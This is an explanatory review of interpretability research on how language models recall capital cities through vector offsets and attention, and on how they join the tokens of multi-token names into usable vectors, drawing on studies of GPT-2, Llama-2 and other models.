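*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes a similar division of labour among attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right type about equally. Subject heads raise the scores of facts about the subject, regardless of the question. When the question is about a capital, both kinds of head would raise the score of the right answer.

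In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a theory of how training could produce this arithmetic. They represent an answer as $a+b$ and the word in the question as $0.1a+b$, apart from noise and irrelevant attributes. Here $a$ stands for the task and $b$ for whatever the two words share. They prove that a simplified transformer learns to extract $a$ and add it to the word when trained on question-and-answer text, but fails when trained only on bare word pairs. They also extracted a capital vector from GPT-2 Medium again and found $x+o\approx y$, where $y$ is the vector for the capital, in two- and three-dimensional projections. However, the proof assumes that the two words share $b$, which a test of a real model has to establish. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some recall tasks with single-token answers.

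### How this differs from a regular offset in the table

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so adding the embedding table's Warsaw - Poland offset to a final hidden state necessarily raises the score of "Warsaw" relative to "Poland". This result therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the relation.

Merullo and colleagues took their vector from the model's feed-forward network while the model was answering an ordinary question. The same vector then worked for other countries in text unrelated to capitals, which no measurement on the table could show.

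Whether $o$ also equals the average offset in the table is a separate question. Lv and colleagues looked at this in the smallest GPT-2, where the feed-forward network of layer 10 makes the capital overtake the country. The network's output was almost at right angles to the unembedding rows of both (cosines of 0.03 for the capital and 0.05 for the country). When they projected the output onto the plane spanned by these two rows, the projection had a cosine of 0.36 with capital minus country.

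To isolate what the feed-forward network adds by itself, they fitted its output as a weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs and the incoming state, plus a constant vector. In the same plane, the constant had a cosine of 0.946 with capital minus country, and the figure for GPT-2 Large was 0.821. The 0.946 is weaker evidence of a word2vec offset than it appears, because a random direction in a two-dimensional plane would exceed it about one time in ten. It also doesn't measure anything outside the plane, where most of the feed-forward output lies.

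In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) ran the parallelogram test on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. Accuracy on capitals rose from 47% to 80% after they applied a transformation that isolates word meaning. On the project's web page, they speculate that their offset and the vector of Merullo and colleagues may be the same. This is still a guess, because they measured geometry without intervening on the model's answers.

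### Recalling an answer and copying it

If late feed-forward networks apply the relation, removing them should hurt performance only on questions that require it. Merullo and colleagues tested this by deleting feed-forward networks from the top layer downwards. They compared a recall version of each task (which they call abstractive), where the answer isn't in the prompt, with a copying version (extractive), where it is.

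For capitals, they made the copying version by stating in the prompt that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The lens then showed no "Poland" stage, and "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 16. The colour task is a tighter comparison because its two versions differ by one letter. The model must turn "brown" into "Brown" when the answer in the worked example is "Silver", and copy "brown" unchanged when it is "silver".

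On the colour task, deleting 24 of BLOOM's feed-forward networks, which hold 39 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on the copying version and by 73 points, to 1%, on the recall version. The same contrast appeared in the other models and on the capitals task, although copying is much easier on that task because the prompt states the answer.

The BLOOM results show that recall depends on something in those networks, but not that it is a constant vector, since deleting 39 billion parameters also removes everything else the networks do. A smaller experiment on GPT-2 Medium comes closer to showing that. Merullo and colleagues deleted roughly the top third of the feed-forward networks, then put the capitalising vector in their place. This raised accuracy on the recall version from 4.5% to 29.5%, which is 72% of the intact model's 41%. Subtracting the vector instead reduced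 accuracy to zero, as expected if its direction carries the relation. But capitalisation was the relation that worked best throughout, and it would be risky to assume the same result for capital cities.

### How far the pattern extends

Merullo and colleagues concentrated on one model because they had to choose by hand which prompt and layer to take $o$ from and which layers to overwrite. They chose layers 18 to 23 because that range gave good results. Choosing settings this way can make the scores higher than they would be on new examples.

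Merullo and colleagues also tried GPT-J. The capitalising vector worked about as well there as in GPT-2 Medium, but the vectors for capital cities and past tense had only weak positive effects. They suggested that GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way, or that they may have picked the wrong layers.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) derived a vector for capitals from GPT-J's attention heads on example prompts, then added it to the model in other contexts. When a sentence about visiting Mongolia broke off at "I was in", GPT-J then continued with Ulaanbaatar. But the vector may only specify the task and leave later layers to look up the capital, so this result doesn't show that GPT-J gets from Mongolia to Ulaanbaatar by adding an offset.

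The type of relation seems to matter too. Merullo and colleagues ran the logit lens on three relations that aren't one-to-one: animal to kind of animal, person to nationality, and country to official language. The subject didn't rise to the top before the answer in any of them. GPT-2 Medium answered 73.2% of the nationality questions and 71.2% of the language questions correctly, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the missing pattern. The model must get these answers another way. Word2vec's offsets failed on similar relations, which makes the parallel with word2vec more convincing.

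Two things weaken this result. It comes from the lens alone, which could easily have missed the subject, especially if the subject was a person's name spanning several tokens. Also, a one-to-one relation doesn't always show the pattern, since noun plurals mostly lacked it.

### The account of Geva and colleagues

In the story so far, attention brings "Poland" to the last position and a feed-forward network turns it into "Warsaw" there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, arrived at almost the reverse. They studied about 1,200 factual statements in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and describe three steps:

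1. Early feed-forward networks enrich the hidden state at the subject's own last token with many facts about the subject.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last position of the text.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers pick out the requested fact from the subject's position and bring it over.

On this account, what travels is already "Warsaw".

Merullo and colleagues tested how information flows through the model by blocking attention. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer dropped by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect at earlier layers.

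To measure the enrichment, they decoded the hidden state at the subject's last token and used Wikipedia paragraphs to judge how many of the top fifty tokens were related to the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward networks cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

To see which component produces the answer, they decoded each update to the last position and checked whether its top token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention update matched for 68.2% of the statements, and at least one feed-forward update matched for 31.3%.

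I don't think those two percentages count against Merullo and colleagues as heavily as they seem to.

The check requires the update itself to decode to the answer. But an update can move the state from country to capital without decoding to the capital. In the smallest GPT-2, Lv and colleagues found that the feed-forward output that put the capital ahead decoded to neither the country nor the capital. Geva and colleagues' count would miss such an update, so 31.3% may be too low for feed-forward networks.

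The better evidence for their account comes from GPT-2 Medium. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is", without a worked example. They swapped the outputs of individual components between prompts to see which ones affected the answer. Feed-forward networks in layers 0, 1, 6 and 9 to 14 built up the state at the country's position. Seven attention heads, in layers 14 to 21, then attended to the country and promoted its capital. This is the mechanism Geva and colleagues described, in the same model that had seemed to add an offset at the last position. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found from the weights alone that many of the heads earlier work had classed as copying heads in GPT-2 Medium also map countries to capitals,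 which is compatible with this result.

So the two accounts probably describe routes that coexist. Merullo and colleagues suggested that when the model can't enrich the subject first, it falls back on copying the bare country name and applies the relation afterwards. Lv and colleagues found both routes within a single attention head of the smallest GPT-2. The head carried the country's name to the last position, and its output already contained some correct capitals before any later feed-forward network acted.

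This makes it hard to tell what a late feed-forward network contributes. If attention has already added a weak signal for "Warsaw", the network may only be amplifying it. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of questions with several correct answers, lists this difficulty among its limitations. It notes that a model may store the same fact in several places, so recall and amplification can alternate from layer to layer.

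### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the "table mug free China" test on a model from 2025 or 2026, but later studies test parts of the explanation.

Lv and colleagues extended their analysis to OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B and report that their main findings generally held, with and without worked examples. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. They found that Qwen-based models differ from the others because attention in their earliest layers contributes more to factual recall than the feed-forward networks do. Results from GPT-2 therefore may not hold for other models, even those with the same general design.

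The most recent interventions on capitals are by Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers, five worked examples and then a country, and edited the hidden state at the country's position. When they replaced the whole state with the one from a prompt about another country, the model gave the other country's capital in 99% of cases. A much smaller edit exchanged only the directions for the two countries. At layer 20, this worked for 73% of pairs when they chose the directions for their average effect on the model's later output, for 2% when they used the countries' unembedding rows, and for none when they used random directions. The middle layers evidently don't read a country along its unembedding row, which is another reason not to infer from regularities in the unembedding matrix that the model uses them.

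All these edits stopped working after layer 21 or 22, when later positions already carried the answer. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that the country's own position matters until the middle layers, but it doesn't show whether attention passes on the country or the capital.

Zahedi and colleagues also asked questions with an intermediate step, such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "Texas" was readable both at "Dallas" and at the last position. Replacing it with another state at the city's position could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, but the model did not use it at the last position. The "Poland" that the lens ranks first in GPT-2 Medium is also at the last position, so the model may not use it either. The test with random words shows that the model can turn a country into its capital there when it receives the right vector. To show that it normally does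 so, one would have to take an ordinary capital question, replace "Poland" with "China" at the last position just before layer 19, and check whether the answer becomes Beijing.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from single-token names, which are the most convenient to study. Zahedi and colleagues used only single-token words, and *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* applied the same filter, which left 47 countries.

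## Why names of several tokens break the search, and how the model joins them

The tests so far were possible because they used only single-token names, but this restriction excluded a large share of the world's countries, mostly the ones that appear least often in texts. To include them, a researcher has to know where in the model a name like New Zealand first has a vector that represents the whole name.

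### What the single-token filter removes

Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, counted the tokens that BERT's tokenizer uses for the name of each United Nations member. The tokenizer keeps 134 of the 193 names (69%) whole. It splits another 25 that are single words, such as Andorra, which becomes "And" and "orra". It splits the remaining 34 because they contain a space.

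| Tokens in the name | Countries | Average mentions in the training text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 74,882 | Uzbekistan |
| 2 | 32 | 68,148 | Comoros |
| 3 | 15 | 8,711 | Grenada |
| 4 or more | 12 | 4,309 | Eswatini |

The three-token names occur about a ninth as often as the single-token ones. The two-token names are nearly as frequent as those with one token, presumably because they include the United States and other well-known names with a space. Across all the countries, frequency explains 38% of the variation in token count. Frequency also correlates strongly with a country's economic output (0.82), so a filtered sample leans towards rich countries.

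A pair can be used only if the capital is also a single token, so 134 is an upper limit. Buenos Aires, Addis Ababa, New Delhi and Mexico City all contain a space, which rules out Argentina, Ethiopia, India and Mexico for BERT and GPT-2. There seems to be no published count for capitals. The closest figure for GPT-2 is the 47 countries that remained in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Earlier work on vector arithmetic by Merullo and colleagues used a list of 248 countries and territories. If the later study started from the same list, it kept fewer than one in five.

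The sample also changes with the tokenizer. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, ran 338,850 lower-case English words through the tokenizers of twelve models. GPT-2's tokenizer kept 7,521 of them whole, Llama-2's kept 8,933 and Gemma-2's kept 28,006. A lower-case list is a poor guide to country names, but it shows how much the set of single-token words can vary. Two models tested on their own single-token countries may be tested on quite different countries, and using only the names that are single tokens in both leaves even fewer pairs.

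Newer tokenizers still split many words into several tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten of them on the 10,000 most frequent English words. DeepSeek's and Mistral's needed about 1.7 tokens per word on average, noticeably more than Claude's or Gemini's. All ten needed more tokens for rarer words, and words drawn at random from a large dictionary took between two and three tokens.

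Country names are an easier case than names in general. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) examines CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of sentences in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organisations. Under the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open models, 87% of the names in the test portion take two or more tokens, so a single-token filter would discard them. The median is three tokens, and a few names take eight to twelve.

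The single-token names that remain also differ from the excluded names in more than spelling. Zhou and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states for the 134 single-token countries. France, a frequent name, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, while Haiti, a rarer one, did with 59. The average effect was small (frequency explained 8% of the variation in similarity), but it makes a word2vec-style test harder. If the vectors of rarer countries lie close together, adding the same offset to each gives results that are also close together, so the right capital is harder to pick out. BERT was also worse at filling in a missing country name in a Wikipedia sentence when the name was rare, with 26% correct against 42% for frequent names.

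All of these countries had a token of their own. Rarity and splitting are therefore two separate obstacles that usually occur together, and an experiment on multi-token names has to say which of the two it is measuring. (Frequency matters again for fitted linear maps.)

### When the answer splits

Merullo and colleagues used the vector that turns "brown" into "Brown" to test the effect of splitting. They repeated the "table mug free China" test with 100 lower-case words whose capitalised form is also a single token, and 100 whose capitalised form splits, such as "purple", which becomes "Pur" and "ple". For a word like "purple", the target was the fragment "Pur".

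The vector worked less well on the words whose capitalised form splits into several tokens. It gave the fragments lower probabilities than the whole words, and the fragments generally ranked lower. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to the number of other words that share a fragment like "Pur".

That explanation is plausible, but capitalised words split because they are infrequent, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of infrequency. The model may simply have a weaker link between "purple" and "Purple" than between "brown" and "Brown". The input was a single token in both groups, so the result concerns answers that split (several of which may share a first token), not subjects that split, such as "New Zealand".

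### How the pieces come together

"North Korea" and "South Korea" end in the same word, so the embedding table supplies the same row (or rows) for "Korea" in both. As with "New Zealand", the model can first combine the whole name at its last token, after attention has brought in information from the earlier tokens.

Researchers call this process detokenization. The term comes from Elhage and colleagues (2022), who found neurons that responded to words such as "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split them into several tokens.

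*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence that models join the tokens of a word. One experiment compared 10,000 real words of two to four tokens with nonsense words made by shuffling the same tokens. A simple classifier had to tell them apart using only Llama-2-7B's hidden state at the last token. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token, accuracy was only 61%, although that token also comes from a familiar sequence of fragments, so the difference seems to depend on the word being complete.

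They then tested whether the last token's state identifies the particular word. They took words that Llama-2 keeps as a single token and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they looked for the row of the embedding table closest to the last token's state. In the middle layers, it was the original word's row in over 80% of cases. For 93.2% of the words, the original word's row was the closest in at least one layer, compared with 66% when the word contained a typing error.

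A word that always splits has no row to compare with. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues put the last token's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote out all the original tokens. States from layers 5 to 7 worked best, with 64% of words repeated correctly. About 13% more were repeated correctly only from some other layer, and 22.6% never were. These failures might mean that the model never joined the words' tokens, or only that this method doesn't work for those words.

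#### Capitals with the country's name split

Kaplan and colleagues also tested the effect of splitting a name separately from the effect of its rarity. They took countries whose names are single tokens in Llama-2, split each name into two tokens, and had the model complete "The capital of [country] is". The model answered correctly for 95% of the countries when the name was whole and 88% when it was split. The countries were the same in both conditions, so splitting alone lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points.

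They then removed the feed-forward updates at the name's last token that decoded to the country's full name. This affected only about 5% of the layers, but accuracy fell from 88% to 41%. Removing the same number of updates at random lowered it only to 74%, so the model's answer depends heavily on the updates that rebuild the name.

The 88% is not an estimate for Burkina Faso, because it comes from frequent countries that the model had processed as single tokens throughout its training. The artificial split may also be harder than a natural one in some respects, because a tokenizer that keeps "Poland" whole almost never produces its fragments in that order, whereas Llama-2 has always processed Calgary as "Cal", "g", "ary".

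#### What the last token loses

That split of Calgary comes from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), in which Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues examined whether the last token stops representing a name's fragments as it comes to represent the whole name. For each layer and distance, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that multiplies a hidden state by a matrix) to recover the current token or one of its neighbours from a hidden state. They tested the probes on the subjects of 5,063 factual statements that Llama-2-7B completed correctly.

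Over the early layers, the probes rapidly lost the ability to recover a subject's last token, or the tokens before it, from the state at that last token. There was no such drop at other tokens. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes can no longer recover "Star" or "Wars" from the state at "Wars", but the state at "Star" doesn't show the same loss. The same drop occurred at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words in Wikipedia, and at those of names in Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large.

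A failed linear probe shows only that the fragment is no longer readable in a simple form. The model can clearly still produce the spelling, since Kaplan and colleagues got it to write out most words from the last token's state. Feucht and colleagues call this loss of readability "erasure", and it is also a poor way to detect names. They built a score from it and used the score to extract likely vocabulary items from 500 Wikipedia articles. Multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences it found for Llama-2, but only 5% for Llama-3. For both models, it missed nearly all the words and names in the text.

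#### How attention finds the right fragments

To bring information from a name's earlier tokens into its last token, attention has to distinguish them from the rest of the text. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) showed, without running the model on any text, that GPT-2's first attention layer has suitable weights for this.

Write $e_i$ for the embedding row of the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ for the position vector that GPT-2 adds to it. An attention head compares position $i$ with an earlier position $j$ by means of a learned matrix $W$. Apart from scaling and a term that depends only on $j$, the score is

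$$(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}=e_iWe_j^{\top}+p_iWp_j^{\top}+p_iWe_j^{\top}+e_iWp_j^{\top}$$

The first term depends only on which two tokens are compared, and the second only on their positions. Kamoda and colleagues computed the first term for pairs of tokens from the vocabulary. When the current token is "tarian", the earlier token with the highest value in one head is "Liber". For "Jackson", another head ranks "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" near the top, so the weights also link the words of a name that contains a space. The second term favours nearby tokens. Together, the terms direct attention to tokens that are close by and likely to belong to the same word or name.

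Some heads do this far more than others. The best of the twelve scored 0.88 at separating tokens that combine with the current one from tokens that don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several scored below 0.5. Weights alone also can't show how the model uses the information that attention retrieves.

### Comparing a word with its own split form

Busigin and Pinter addressed that question in 2026 with the most detailed study of detokenization so far. They took English words that the tokenizer keeps whole and ran each one through the model twice, once as a single token and once artificially split. The single-token run served as a reference for what the split word should have become. Most of their results are for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0.

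Their measure is the cosine similarity between two late hidden states, one at the single token and one at the last fragment of the split version:

$$c=\cos\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{split}},\,h^{(30)}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

They chose layer 30 because the final layer reshapes the state to predict the next token. A high $c$ means the model reaches nearly the same state despite the split. The model's most likely next token also matched the one for the whole word more often when $c$ was high. It matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest $c$, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

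Where a word is split can greatly change the model's predictions. When "advanced" is split as "ad|vanced", the model predicts almost the same continuations as it does for the whole word, such as "technology". With "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would make "draft" and "diet", so it has evidently treated the final "d" as the start of a new word. A linguist would choose "advance|d", so splitting a word into sensible fragments doesn't guarantee a good result. The same is true of "shown", where "sh|own" scores 0.96 and "show|n" only 0.29.

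#### Separating attention from the feed-forward network

To find out which parts of the model join the fragments, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words in which one word succeeds (has a high $c$) and the other fails. They then copied one component's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one, and let the model finish. If that component carries the information needed for joining, the failed run should move towards the successful word.

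In 6,409 of the pairs, the two words end in the same fragment. For example, "po|or" is close to "poor" (0.91), while "err|or" is far from "error" (0.48). Both end in the token "or", so any difference between them at that position must come from the earlier fragment through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 from "po|or" into "err|or" moves the second run towards "poor". On average, this kind of copying raised similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful run itself. That closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs, more than copying any other single component at any layer.

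In the other 6,254 pairs, the two words begin with the same fragment, like "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Attention brings almost the same information from "fo" in both runs. Copying attention's layer-1 output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer-1 feed-forward network's output closed 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier fragment to the last position, and the feed-forward network combines it with the fragment already there.

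The two figures of 53% come from different sets of pairs, so they can't be added together. In each case, other layers and components account for nearly half the gap.

Two controls make the attention result more convincing. On a measure that suits both, the operation closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect is much stronger for fragments of a word than for neighbouring words in general. Copying the attention output also raised the share of cases in which the model's top prediction for what came next matched that of the successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6%, whereas copying from an unrelated word gave 3.9%.

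Three of the 32 attention heads in layer 1 account for most of the effect, but the vectors they output have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding row of the whole word. So the attention output is not yet a usable vector for the word.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward network's next step as retrieving the word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter disagree. When they multiplied the output of the layer-1 feed-forward network by factors from 0 to 4, the similarity to the whole word changed smoothly, without a threshold. They concluded that the network computes a continuous transformation rather than looking up stored entries. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence because they scaled the output after the network had computed it, and halving a retrieved vector would also roughly halve its effect. Which account is correct makes little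 difference for finding a name's vector.

#### Longer words and other models

Joining more fragments takes more layers. Busigin and Pinter copied the entire hidden state at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama-2-7B, that was layer 2 for two fragments, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The fragments in between help by passing on information about the first one. Corrupting all the intermediate positions of a five-token word at layer 2 lowered the similarity at the last fragment by 21%.

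They repeated the measurements on twelve models from eight families, with between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. Attention and the feed-forward network played the same roles in all twelve, but the depth at which they did so varied widely. The last three columns of this table show the first layer that closed 80% of the gap, for words of two, three and four tokens.

| Model | How it encodes position | Layers | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
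|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi make attention depend directly on the distance between two tokens. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT instead learn a separate vector for each absolute position, so they have to compute from two of these vectors whether one token immediately precedes another. Busigin and Pinter suggest that these models need more layers because of this extra computation, but they haven't tested the explanation.

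All six models with rotary encoding finished early, and all five with learned positions finished late. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are a useful comparison because they share a tokenizer and training data but encode position differently, though their difference in size makes the comparison imperfect.

This is a reason to be cautious about results from GPT-2, which much of the research on countries and capitals uses. At an early layer where Llama-2 has already joined the tokens of a name, GPT-2 XL may not have joined them yet.

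#### Predicting whether a split will succeed

Since the joining happens early, the early layers should show whether it has worked. Busigin and Pinter took the splits with similarity scores in the top and bottom fifths and averaged each group's hidden states at the layer that closes 80% of the gap. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction, and classified a new split word by projecting its hidden state onto it.

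They scored the result by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. For Llama-2-7B, it was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words inside Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words on their own and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they exclude the middle three-fifths of the splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart.

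Researchers studying relations could use such a probe to flag names whose tokens the model has joined badly before they run an offset test. A direction fitted on isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences, so it also works outside the exact setting it was fitted in. But Busigin and Pinter fitted and tested it only on words that have a single-token form.

### Names that have no single-token form

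The method requires a single-token version of each word. "New Zealand" has none in GPT-2, and neither do most multi-token names in most tokenizers, so there is no $h_{\text{whole}}$ to compare with. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that detokenization probably matters most for proper names and rare words, and that their method can't show whether the same mechanism applies to them.

Some evidence suggests that models join the tokens of a name much as they join the pieces of a split word. Kaplan and colleagues could recover most of the words that a tokenizer naturally splits from their last token, and Feucht and colleagues saw the same loss of information about individual pieces in names and in split words. The first attention layer of GPT-2 also links "Jackson" to "Peter" much as it links "tarian" to "Liber". None of these results measure how good the resulting vector is for a particular name.

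Morand and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on names. They trained a prompt vector that makes a model write out a name from the hidden state at the name's last token, with no other text to copy from. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the CoNLL-2003 names exactly. The same method recovered only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the models aren't just storing the last few tokens of any text.

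When Morand and colleagues sorted the names by length and by frequency in the training text, frequency was the main factor, and the number of tokens mattered less. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that splitting a country's name does little harm when the country is mentioned often. A rare country may cause trouble mainly because its name seldom appears in the training text, so giving it a single token might not help much.

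The other 35% of names didn't come back exactly. When the model was also given the original sentence, accuracy rose to 93%. Morand and colleagues concluded that the last token often doesn't hold the complete name, since the model can get the spelling from the earlier tokens. But a relation test doesn't require exact spelling. Many of the failures were close in meaning to the original, and a vector can represent a country well enough to find its capital without containing every letter of the country's name.

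### Where to read a name's vector

For a multi-token name, the natural vector to use is the hidden state at the last token, after the early layers have joined the fragments. The last token may not be the best choice, and the next section covers the alternative of averaging over all the name's tokens.

The right layer depends on the model and on the longest name in the sample. By the thresholds in the table, layer 5 is a reasonable starting point for names of up to four tokens in Llama-2-7B, and layer 17 in GPT-2 XL. But in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the word became harder to recover in the later layers, possibly because the state had begun to represent a prediction of the next token. So it makes sense to try several layers from the threshold up to about the middle of the network, and to choose among them using pairs left out of the final test.

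Single-token names need the same treatment. If France's vector comes from the embedding table and New Zealand's comes from layer 6, the difference between them includes everything the six layers added to New Zealand's. The researcher should run each country's name through the model in the same sentence template and read every vector at the same layer, at the last token of the name. The result then applies to hidden states, not to the embedding table.

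It also helps to check that the model has joined each name's tokens before attributing a failure to the relation. One way is to have the model repeat each name from its vector, as Kaplan and colleagues did. Another is to check whether Guinea, Equatorial Guinea and Papua New Guinea have clearly different vectors at the chosen layer. It is better to keep the names that fail and report their results separately, because dropping them would bring back the bias towards frequently mentioned countries.

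## Getting one vector for a name and doing arithmetic with it

Researchers usually represent a name by the hidden state at its last token, but they have also averaged the hidden states of all its tokens or transformed the resulting vector with a matrix. The choice matters for arithmetic because the offset between two names' vectors includes every difference the vectors encode, including differences in spelling and length.

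### Four candidates

Suppose that a name has $m$ tokens, with embedding rows $e_1,\dots,e_m$ and hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_m$ after some layer. The main candidates for a single vector are:

1. the average of the embedding rows, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i e_i$
2. the last-token state, $h_m$
3. the average of the hidden states, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i h_i$
4. a transformed state such as $Lh_m$, where $L$ is a matrix that a researcher either fits to data or builds from the model's own weights

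Averaging a name's embedding rows doesn't require running the model, but the order of the tokens can't be recovered from the average. Names with more tokens also tend to get shorter vectors. If the rows have length 1 and are roughly at right angles, the average of two has length about 0.71 and the average of three about 0.58. In Athens - Greece + New Zealand, New Zealand would then count for less than the shorter names. Rescaling every vector to length 1 fixes this difference.

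Averaging hidden states keeps some information about order, since later states depend on earlier tokens. But when New Zealand and New Delhi follow the same prefix, the state at "New" is identical for both, because it depends only on that token and the ones before it. If each name has two tokens, this shared state makes up half of each average, which brings the vector for New Zealand closer to the vector for another country's capital.

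The last-token state avoids this, but it depends on how well the model has joined the tokens.

### Making the model write the name back

A vector for a name should at least identify the name. To test this, Morand and colleagues ran a model on a sentence from CoNLL-2003 and recorded the hidden state $z$ at the last token of a name. They then started a new run with only two input vectors: $z$, used in place of a token embedding, and a learned prompt vector $\theta$. The generated text counted as correct only if it matched the name exactly.

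Training changes $\theta$ and leaves the model as it is. It maximises the log probability of the name's tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$, summed over all the training names:

$$\sum_{\text{names}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p\left(t_j\mid z,\theta,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}\right)$$

Each layer has its own $\theta$, shared by all names. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, $\theta$ has 2,560 numbers, while the training sentences contain 7,820 different names. So $\theta$ can hardly store the names, and the model has to get them from $z$ and its own weights. Phi-2 reproduced none of the names when a random vector replaced $\theta$.

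The best scores, about 65%, came from middle-layer states of Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B. In the version with context, where Phi-2 could copy from the original sentence, the score for its layer-20 states rose from 64% to 93%.

Context helped surprisingly little on the control with arbitrary three-token sequences, raising Phi-2 from 9% to only 19%. With the sentence in view, the model only had to find the last token and copy it with the two tokens before it. It evidently finds the boundaries of a name much more easily than those of an arbitrary span, so the 93% largely measures how well the model can find a name in a text and is a poor guide to what $z$ contains.

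The 65% probably understates what $z$ contains, partly because the score depends on $\theta$ as well as on $z$. When Morand and colleagues used the prompt vector from the version with context on the version without it, Phi-2 reproduced 41% of names, compared with 64% with the right prompt vector. A better prompt might recover more names from the same states.

Exact matching is also strict. In a random sample of Phi-2's failures, "Rangoon" came back as "Yangon" and "Major" as "John Major", which are other names for the same city and politician. "WARSAW" became "WAWRZAWA", which is garbled but still recognizable. Other failures were real errors. "Wenchang" came back as "Changsha", a different Chinese city, and an error like that would ruin a test on capitals.

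Frequency affected the score more than the number of tokens did (see the previous section). For frequent names, the last-token state in the middle layers worked almost as if the whole name were in the vocabulary. Morand and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted a vector until the model wrote a given name from it. This worked for almost any name of reasonable length, so the failures on rare names arise because the model usually doesn't put the spelling in the vector, not because the vector lacks room for it.

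### How the candidates compare

Morand and colleagues compared the candidates on Phi-2. Without the original sentence, the results were:

| Vector | Names reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| Embedding row of the last token | 33% |
| Average of the embedding rows | 51% |
| Last-token state, best middle layer | 64% |

The 33% is higher than one might expect from the row for one fragment of a name. Only about 13% of the names are a single token, so at least 20 percentage points must come from longer names that the model inferred from their last token.

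Averaging the rows includes the other fragments but not their order. For example, the model wrote "ITALY" as "YALIT". The last-token state does better than this average even though it comes from one position, so the layers must have added more to it than a list of fragments.

In the middle layers, averaging the hidden states worked better than using the last token alone, both with and without the sentence. Passing either vector through a fitted linear layer, $Wz+b$, improved the score again. Morand and colleagues call this "cleaning" and suggest that it removes features of the context unrelated to the name. In Phi-2, however, $W$ has about 6.6 million weights, and training adjusts them to raise the same score that the comparison uses, so the matrix may instead simply convert middle-layer states into a form that works better as input to the model.

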